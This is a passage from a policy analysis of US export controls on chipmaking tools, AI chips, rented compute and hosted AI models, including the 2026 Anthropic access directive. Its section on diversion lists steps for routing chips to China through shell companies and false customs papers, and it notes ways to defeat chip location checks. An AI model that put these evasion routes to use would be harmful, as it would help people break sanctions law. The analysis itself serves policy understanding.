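Retaliation can also make an ally more willing to act against China. Reiners describes a hawkish turn in the EU, which is developing powerful trade measures against Beijing because of Chinese industrial overcapacity and control of supply chains. But European governments mainly want to protect their own industries and do not share the American interest in holding back Chinese AI. Reiners argues that the EU even benefits when Chinese models compete with closed American ones. Stronger fear of China may therefore lead Europe to tax Chinese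 cars without making it more willing to stop ASML's sales to China.

### What allied companies have lost so far

The damage to allied companies is smaller than the size of the Chinese market suggests, at least for now. By late 2026 China's share of ASML's revenue had fallen from a third to about a fifth. The controls may explain some of that fall, but the AI boom has also lowered China's share by greatly increasing demand for chipmaking tools from other customers. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the bill would endanger up to $9 billion in sales.

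A lost Chinese order costs much less if another customer wants the product. South Korean memory makers lost most of the Chinese market for HBM after the controls of December 2024, but memory has since been so scarce that they can sell it elsewhere. In the invented example, the ally loses the full 4 billion only if its firms find no other buyers. If they could replace 3 billion of it, joining would cost the ally nothing overall. The shortage has made it unusually cheap for allies to join now, though ASML cannot transfer a service contract for a machine in Shanghai to another buyer. If demand for AI chips weakens, the same controls will cost allied companies more, and their governments will have more reason to allow sales.

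## Controlling AI chips and rented computing power

AI chips are much harder to track than lithography machines. A lithography machine fills a room, and ASML knows where each one is because its engineers service it. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, eight fit in one server, and people on other continents can use them over a network. To control the chips, BIS has to define which ones need a licence, then find out where they go and who uses them.

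### Measuring a chip

Since October 2023 BIS has sorted AI chips by two numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines the main one, total processing performance (TPP), as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. In practice, TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length cancels most of that advantage. If a chip's TPP differs across bit lengths, the highest value counts. Nvidia often prints a figure twice as high in its brochures, but BIS ignores it because it applies only when half the numbers are zero.

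The other number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon (its "die") in square millimetres. A limit on TPP alone would let a manufacturer replace one large chip with four small ones, each below the limit. Each small chip would have a quarter of the large chip's TPP but the same performance density.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip falls under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List if it meets any line of this table.

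| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia's H100 was the leading AI chip when BIS wrote the rule. It has the same processor as the later H200, which Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* rates at 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The H100's TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16, or 15,832, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4, and it would need a licence on that ground too.

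For the H20, Nvidia used the same silicon but disabled much of it, leaving 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or a TPP of 2,368. The same calculation gives 4,800 for 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which matches the example in the rule. BIS counts the whole die, including the disabled parts, so the H20's density is 2,368 / 814, or 2.9. Its TPP was 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density was just under 3.2, the level at which the rule also covers some chips below that threshold.

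| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory speed (GB per second) | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | caught |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | just below |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | caught |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's total processing performance but faster memory. The 2023 limits treated it as a weak chip because they did not measure memory speed. That speed matters a great deal when a model is answering questions, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as the model generates text. A company training a large model would much prefer H100s, but the H20 is a good chip for running a finished model.

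In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a limit on memory speed and opened the way for exports of Nvidia's H200 to China. Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second became eligible for case-by-case review. BIS seems to have set these limits to fit existing products. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence to export it to China.

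The January rule eases review only for buyers located in China. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, which looks odd. An exporter also has to list the Chinese customers who will use the chips remotely.

### Three rounds of rules

BIS has revised its chip controls roughly once a year. In October 2022 it required licences for chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia cut the data rate to 400 gigabytes per second and kept selling chips with nearly the same computing power to China under the names A800 and H800.

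In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection speed test and introduced one based on performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to many countries besides China, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China. BIS expected to approve applications for most of the added countries, but it wanted to know about the sales because buyers can send chips imported without a licence on to another country.

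In December 2024 BIS moved from controlling finished chips to controlling what goes into making them. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* describes a new entry for high-bandwidth memory and two new foreign direct product rules. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List that week. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* explains that the aim was to weaken China's ability to make its own advanced chips, whereas the earlier TPP limits restricted what it could buy.

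### Rented compute comes under control

None of this applied to a Chinese company that rented chips abroad. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and confirmed this in 2014. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a typical arrangement, which seems to have broken no American law. An Indonesian telecoms company bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell servers, with about 2,300 chips, for a data centre in Jakarta, and a Shanghai company was to use them.

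The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has been in force since 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that gives a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. In export law, knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

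"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, so the Jakarta data centre would be well over the limit. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model behind its breakthrough of January 2025, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. On 760 H800s, the same training would take about five months. A data centre under the limit can therefore still rent Chinese customers enough compute to repeat a leading Chinese project of two years ago, but nowhere near enough to train a frontier model of 2026.

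BIS tried to anticipate ways around the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't split one large cluster into several small ones on paper. The control also applies if a data centre later changes its customers. A company that buys chips for Indonesian banks and then rents them to a Chinese laboratory needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS also doesn't exempt foreign goods with only a little American content, as American rules often do. A customer could still rent from several unconnected operators and stay below the limit with each, though a single large training run is hard to spread over separate sites.

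Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows its visitors, need no licence under this control because BIS considers them less of a threat. But a social media company can train a recommender and a language model on the same chips, and the operator renting out those chips mostly sees how many the company has rented and for how long. So BIS will have to rely on what customers tell operators, and on operators' willingness to question valuable customers.

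The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whether or not Chinese customers will use the chips. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments, but not from other licence requirements. An American cloud company can therefore put chips in Malaysia without a licence, but it still needs one to rent Chinese customers chips totalling more than 12 million TPP. A Malaysian competitor needs permission to get the chips, which gives American companies an advantage in the local market. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS has warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and stricter chip licensing.

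| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect, with 30 days' grace for some shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit must have a licence or face future export restrictions |

The rule's drafting was unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Operators relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and some may argue in court that BIS cannot now reinterpret them. The rule also formally removed the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, which BIS had never enforced.

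### The test for foundries

A Chinese company can also design its own AI chip and pay a foreign factory, or foundry, to make it. The foundry sees the design and the customer's name but may not know who will get the chips. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which denied dealing with Huawei.

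In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under this rule, BIS now presumes that any logic chip made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer is an AI chip that needs a licence, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), an article in the South Korean trade paper ETNews, describes three ways to rebut this presumption: the designer could be one that the US government had approved, the foundry could verify the chip itself, or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion (the H100 has 80 billion).

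Small design companies without American approval mostly relied on checks by foundries and packagers. A Chinese investor could set up such a company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip into parts with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and order them from a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. The November 2026 rule therefore leaves only the approved-designer route for companies that are based, or have a parent, in China, the five newly restricted countries or several others. Honest start-ups in Singapore also lose the quicker routes, as do the packagers that served them. Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean, including Samsung.

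### How a chip gets to China

Diversion usually takes advantage of a sale that looks lawful. A typical case goes like this:

1. Somebody sets up or takes over a company in a country where advanced chips need no licence, as in Singapore and Malaysia before November 2026.
2. The company orders servers from a manufacturer or distributor and names itself as the user. Nvidia sells many of its chips through such firms, so it may never meet the final customer.
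3. The servers arrive at a real data centre, where an inspector would find everything in order.
4. The company sells them on, and a freight forwarder takes them to China, often through Hong Kong and with false customs papers.
5. The Chinese buyer installs them and pays independent technicians for repairs.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and misdescribed the goods on shipping documents.

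The largest suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese games business in 2023 and quickly became a major buyer of Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026), investigators have looked into whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which would have been illegal all along. They have also looked into whether it supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, which BIS's own opinions had treated as lawful.

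An official can test the first suspicion by counting servers. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign of diversion. But Nvidia, as the seller, has an interest in the result, and a visit shows only where the servers are that day. BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, so it was badly placed to check for itself.

Rhodium Group summarises reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that officials then held up an Entity List designation for months, although Treasury Secretary Bessent and others pressed for one. The government acted after the case drew publicity. In November Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The remote-access rule followed within days, and Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip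 loophole* (2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. On 23 November BIS put seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List, three of them with Megaspeed in their names (日本時事新聞, *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒*, 2026).

If these reports are right, existing law was adequate to control the hardware but BIS did not apply it, so new rules would not have helped with that part of the case. Listing a company also has little effect once it has its chips, because a listing stops further purchases but the servers already delivered keep working.

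### How much gets through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, partly because Nvidia does not publish sales by final user. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS had to extrapolate from scattered reports of smuggling. The Financial Times used contracts, company filings and people in the business to trace Nvidia chips that entered China in three months of 2025. It found at least $1 billion worth, which includes only the sales its reporters could find.

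If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, the $12 billion in the Megaspeed case would buy 300,000 chips, twice the CNAS estimate for all of 2024. This is only a rough guide to what one intermediary could add, because newer chips cost more, the deals covered more than one year, and there is no public evidence that most of the hardware left Southeast Asia. Still, one large buyer that escaped attention could account for more chips than all the small smugglers prosecutors have caught.

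Rented compute should be easier to count, because data centres are large and their operators keep records of customers. But until November 2026 renting was legal and operators had no duty to report it. Outsiders know of particular contracts, such as the one in Jakarta, but not what share of the total they make up. If operators apply for licences, their applications should give BIS a much better figure by the 17 February 2027 deadline.

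### Checking where a chip is

Many supporters of stricter controls want chips to report their own location. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills that Amodei asked Congress to pass, would require this for controlled chips sent abroad. The version introduced in 2025 would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it shouldn't.

Satellite positioning works badly inside data centres and is fairly easy to fake, so most proposals for locating chips time a signal instead. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the number, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more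 than 1,000 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so cheating can only make the chip look farther away than it is.

The method has some gaps. Someone who extracted a chip's key could use it to answer from a computer in Singapore while the chip ran in China, though a well-made chip makes extraction difficult. An owner can also disconnect a chip from the internet. BIS would then know only that the chip had stopped responding, which could mean smuggling, a fault or a customer that keeps its network closed for security. Still, a small agency could use a list of 5,000 unresponsive chips at one address to decide where to send its inspector. This information might have settled within days the questions about Megaspeed that an investigation had left open for months.

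In late 2025, Nvidia built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. A voluntary check catches few smugglers, but the software suggests that the method can work on existing chips. Nvidia has opposed any mechanism that would let someone else switch off its chips, because attackers might find a way to use it.

Location checks also make American chips less attractive to Beijing. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, they cited the calls in Congress for tracking. This is a drawback for anyone who wants China to remain dependent on American chips. And the checks don't stop Chinese customers from renting computing power abroad, because a chip in Malaysia can work for a customer in Shanghai without leaving its declared location.

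### What strict enforcement would change

In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated how much enforcing the controls matters. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In a loose scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through big American cloud companies. The case-by-case review in the November rule would allow this. In a strict scenario, the government stops smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be than the Chinese total in each scenario.

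| | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In 2027 Chinese companies would have about 14% (one-seventh) of the American total under loose controls and about 8% (one-twelfth) under strict ones. If the American total is the same in both cases, strict enforcement would reduce their compute by roughly two-fifths. The difference is an indirect estimate of how much compute they would get through renting, smuggling and licensed purchases that Washington could stop. By 2030 the difference would be 13 or 14% of the American total, whether China's own output grows slowly or fast.

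Rhodium estimates a smaller gap than Forethought's nine to one, partly because Rhodium counts rented chips as available to China. Its estimate also depends heavily on forecasts of Chinese production, which have often been wrong.

### China's own chips

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had a TPP of about 12,500, or four-fifths of an H100's. Even if all 200,000 chips had been 910Cs, they would have provided about as much compute as 160,000 H100s, only slightly more than CNAS's estimate of what smugglers had brought into China the year before. Anthropic puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's.

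China's factories lack both EUV machines and enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Without EUV, SMIC has to expose each wafer more times to print fine circuits, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Each Huawei 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so the 7 million stacks that Epoch AI estimates Samsung shipped in December 2024 would be enough for about 875,000 chips. Once Huawei has used up its stockpiles, its output will depend on smuggled memory and on how quickly Changxin Memory Technologies learns to make HBM.

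Huawei compensates for weaker chips by joining more of them together. Its systems of hundreds of Ascends can outperform one of Nvidia's racks, but they use much more electricity, which China has in abundance. They also need more chips, so this approach does not help while chips are scarce. Rhodium's fast and slow cases for 2030 differ mainly in whether China solves its problems with tools and memory.

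### The gap between models

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. It combined many benchmarks into one scale and measured how long Chinese models took to match the scores of American ones. The comparison that found a difference of only 2.7% used scores from a single moment, and a few points on a test can represent half a year of work or very little. These comparisons also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the published gap was smaller than the real one during the months when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the market.

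A gap of several months looks small given a sixfold or sevenfold advantage in compute. One reason is that followers need less compute, because they know which methods have worked, can read much of the research and can train on the leader's outputs. Another is that compute has diminishing returns, so several times as much produces only a somewhat better model. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers.

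Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, which means it doubled about every five or six months. If model quality depended on training compute alone, doubling America's compute advantage would extend its lead over China by five or six months. The extension would be longer if growth has slowed since 2024, and shorter if Chinese companies found ways to train equally good models with less compute. This estimate is crude, but it makes the argument for strict controls testable.

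### Preserving a lead or speeding up a rival

As Rhodium explains the dispute, supporters of strict controls think the next few years matter most, because AI that improves AI may soon make a lead permanent. Opponents such as Jensen Huang expect AI to progress more gradually and think tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner.

If opponents are right that strict controls make China's output grow fast, and it would grow slowly under loose ones, Rhodium's figure for 2030 is 5 under either policy, instead of 17 under strict controls and 5 under loose ones. Strict controls would then give the United States no advantage in 2030, though they would still produce a wider gap in the years before. They would leave the United States worse off in 2030 only if they sped up Chinese production by more than the difference between Rhodium's two forecasts.

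Opponents of strict controls have a better case after 2030. In the example, both policies lead to the same gap, but under strict controls China would have large chip factories and Washington would have nothing left to withhold. Under loose controls China would still rely partly on American chips, which Washington could cut off in a crisis. The choice therefore depends a good deal on when advanced AI arrives, since someone who expects the decisive period in 2027 or 2028 has little reason to worry about Chinese factories in 2033.

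Beijing's refusal of the H200 is weaker evidence against Huang than it seems, because the offer came after three years of controls. A government that has lost its supply once may reasonably distrust the seller, so the controls Huang criticised could also have caused the refusal.

The order books of Chinese chipmakers would provide better evidence. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a ban on Nvidia's chips would add little to its output. If Huawei has spare capacity and Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips because they prefer them, a ban would give Huawei extra sales and more money for research. The shortage of HBM suggests that the first case is closer to the truth for now, but that could change within a few years.

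By the same reasoning, banning chip sales to China gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, but banning sales of chipmaking tools limits how many customers they can supply. A policymaker worried mainly about Chinese self-reliance could therefore allow chip sales while still blocking sales of lithography machines and memory. The United States partly did this when it licensed H200 chip sales to China and kept its controls on tools.

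The new rule on renting should also test the supporters' claim that leaks keep the gap between models small. If they are right, the gap should grow by about half a year after February 2027. The result would be hard to interpret if BIS licensed much of the renting or failed to enforce the rule. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between its two scenarios may be the most likely outcome, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence at the White House will keep the United States from committing to either.

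## Controlling AI models, and the effect on allies

Chip controls limit how much computing power a rival has, but a finished model can do harm with fairly little of it. In June 2026 the US government tried to control models directly by barring all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The ban included citizens of the countries the US was asking to restrict their sales to China. The government lifted it 18 days later.

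### Files, services and published weights

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about 13 minutes. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, contrasts weights with chips, which are heavy and come from only a few manufacturers. A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice. The thief still needs hardware to run the copy, but a single server with eight H200 chips could probably run a model of that size.

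Most customers never receive a model's weights. The developer keeps them in a data centre and sells access to the model over a network. In one respect, this makes a hosted model easier to control than a chip. A chip keeps working after delivery even if the seller's government later withdraws its approval, whereas a developer can cut off access to a hosted model within hours.

Switching the model off for some people and not others is much harder. Developers often don't know their customers' nationality, and many customers build the model into products that other people use. Users can also lie about their purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. The group had posed as a security firm doing authorised tests.

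The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. After that, nobody can recall the copies or monitor how people use them, so a government has to act before release.

Governments have tried to control software before. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but by 1996 it had moved most commercial encryption to ordinary Commerce Department controls because the mathematics was already public. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on intrusion software. The definitions were so vague that they covered legitimate security testing, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule to implement them after researchers and companies objected. Encryption is an imperfect guide to frontier models, whose weights are secret and need expensive hardware. Intrusion software is a closer parallel because attackers and defenders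 use the same tools.

### Eighteen days in June

The Trump administration had opposed licensing AI models. In May 2026 Trump delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting of new models because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On 2 June he issued a reduced version, under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models, mainly for cyber capabilities, for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory authority, and the order cited none.

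Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, was available to the public. The licence requirement covered access by any foreign national, including Anthropic employees in the United States. The government worried that people could get around the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks.

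According to Axios' *Scoop*, another company had alerted the administration, which then tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. An official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

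People close to the events gave different explanations for the directive. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports two other theories. One is that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company a powerful version of one of its models without White House permission. The other is that the directive continued the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

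On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. All were US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this arrangement should not become "the long-term default".

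Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 began returning worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 went to American organisations first, and Anthropic said it would work with the government to extend access to foreign partners, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

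The government kept its influence over releases. In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

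### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's directive was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to confidentially tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security points out that BIS often sends these letters about specific customers, such as firms that may be working on weapons of mass destruction. BIS had never used one so broadly.

The letter cited two legal authorities. A section of the Export Control Reform Act lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation also lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave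 BIS factual grounds to fear that risk. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

The government also had to show that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. BIS's opinions on rented computing power, and another from 2011, suggested that it does not. BIS had long held that foreigners could use software on an American server without an export licence if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

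Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a foreigner's use of Fable 5 inside the United States is a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. A user sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or source code.

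The Commerce Department might reply that a rival can acquire the technology indirectly by training its own model on those answers. The essay compares this to reverse engineering, in which a programmer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from object code, the form that a computer runs. BIS nevertheless excludes object code from its definition of a deemed export, so the possibility of extracting a technology does not seem to be enough to meet that definition.

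The essay also discusses a suggestion by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This argument avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the directive covered the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or items.

Congress had already begun to address remote access with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over a network. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, the bill's Senate sponsors said that the present law "does not explicitly address" such access. That weakens the government's claim to have the power already, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.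 The bill would also apply only to items under BIS's jurisdiction, so the government would still have to establish that a model is such an item. The clearest basis would have been the control list entry for model weights that the Biden administration added in January 2025. The Trump administration did not enforce that entry and has since removed it.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the directive in a federal court in Washington. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and it said that losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that the directive went beyond the export control statute. It also argued that no existing control classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, TechRadar's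 *'Way out of line'* reports, and it relied on a legal protection for "informational materials". Courts seldom rule on orders that are no longer in force, so the government's withdrawal of the directive may have ended the best chance of a ruling on these arguments.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Directive of 12 June 2026 | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| BIS opinions on remote access | Narrowed by the November 2026 rule on rented chips, but not wholly overturned |
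| Control-list entry for model weights | Removed on 19 November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026; still pending in the Senate at the end of June |
| Legion's lawsuit | Filed on 23 June 2026; no known ruling |

BIS therefore has no published rule on foreigners' use of hosted models. A company that received another such letter would still have to decide quickly whether to obey it or risk penalties while a court considered the matter. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied within hours.

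### How allies reacted

In early June, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos. The EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, objected to relying on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. She wanted to reserve European data and the European market mainly for European companies.

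CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on transatlantic relations, notes that European leaders had just announced a plan to rely less on American cloud services, chips and models. The directive gave them another argument for a policy they had already chosen. Cameron Kerry of Brookings makes a similar point about the rest of the world in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), which counts 46 countries that are putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects. Many of these projects must have started before June, so the figures show how widespread the wish for independence is but are weak evidence of the directive's effect.

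Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. President Obama assured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry thinks the Anthropic directive did similar damage because it "brands allies as adversaries". Its wording did treat a Dutch security researcher the same as a Russian one, but the comparison may overstate the harm, since the directive lasted less than three weeks and involved no spying.

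IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes the European view that Washington used a "kill switch" against Europe. It argues that the government was probably trying to deal with a safety problem and that export control was the only legal tool immediately available. The ban applied to foreigners because export law restricts foreign access, but in practice Americans lost the models too. If this is right, Europeans have less reason to suspect hostility, but they still lost the models without warning because of a dispute to which they were not a party.

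In mid-June, while the ban was still in force, Lutnick offered allies a partial remedy at the G7 summit in Evian, France, by proposing to give "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest frontier models. CEPA thinks allied cooperation may be the only realistic way to control models, but warns that the US government could grant or remove the access at will, and that allies would compete for it. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a gap in capability and cybersecurity between countries with access and those without.

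The terms were still unclear months later. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that one uncertainty about the unpublished framework was whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally cannot plan around promised access without knowing what it must do to keep that access.

Reliable access to American models could be a valuable reward for joining chip controls. In the invented example, joining costs the ally that sells chipmaking tools 3 billion a year after counting its gain in security. If access were worth 3.5 billion a year to the ally, it would join without any other payment. If it expected to be cut off a fifth of the time, access would be worth only 2.8 billion, and it would keep selling to China. Cutoffs could reduce the value by more than a fifth, because companies that build products on a model cannot easily replace it at short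 notice.

The directive also made American policy look inconsistent. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, who called it "baffling" that the government had loosened controls on chips for China while cutting off close allies from Anthropic's models. The administration was also running a programme to promote American AI exports. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, a spokesperson said the administration was balancing innovation and national security.

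### Weighing the security case

The best argument for the directive is that, if officials had good reason to think attackers could misuse a model available to hundreds of millions of people, a short suspension would limit the damage while they investigated. They could reverse the suspension later, but they could not undo a successful attack on a hospital or a bank. They also obtained safety commitments from Anthropic before lifting the suspension.

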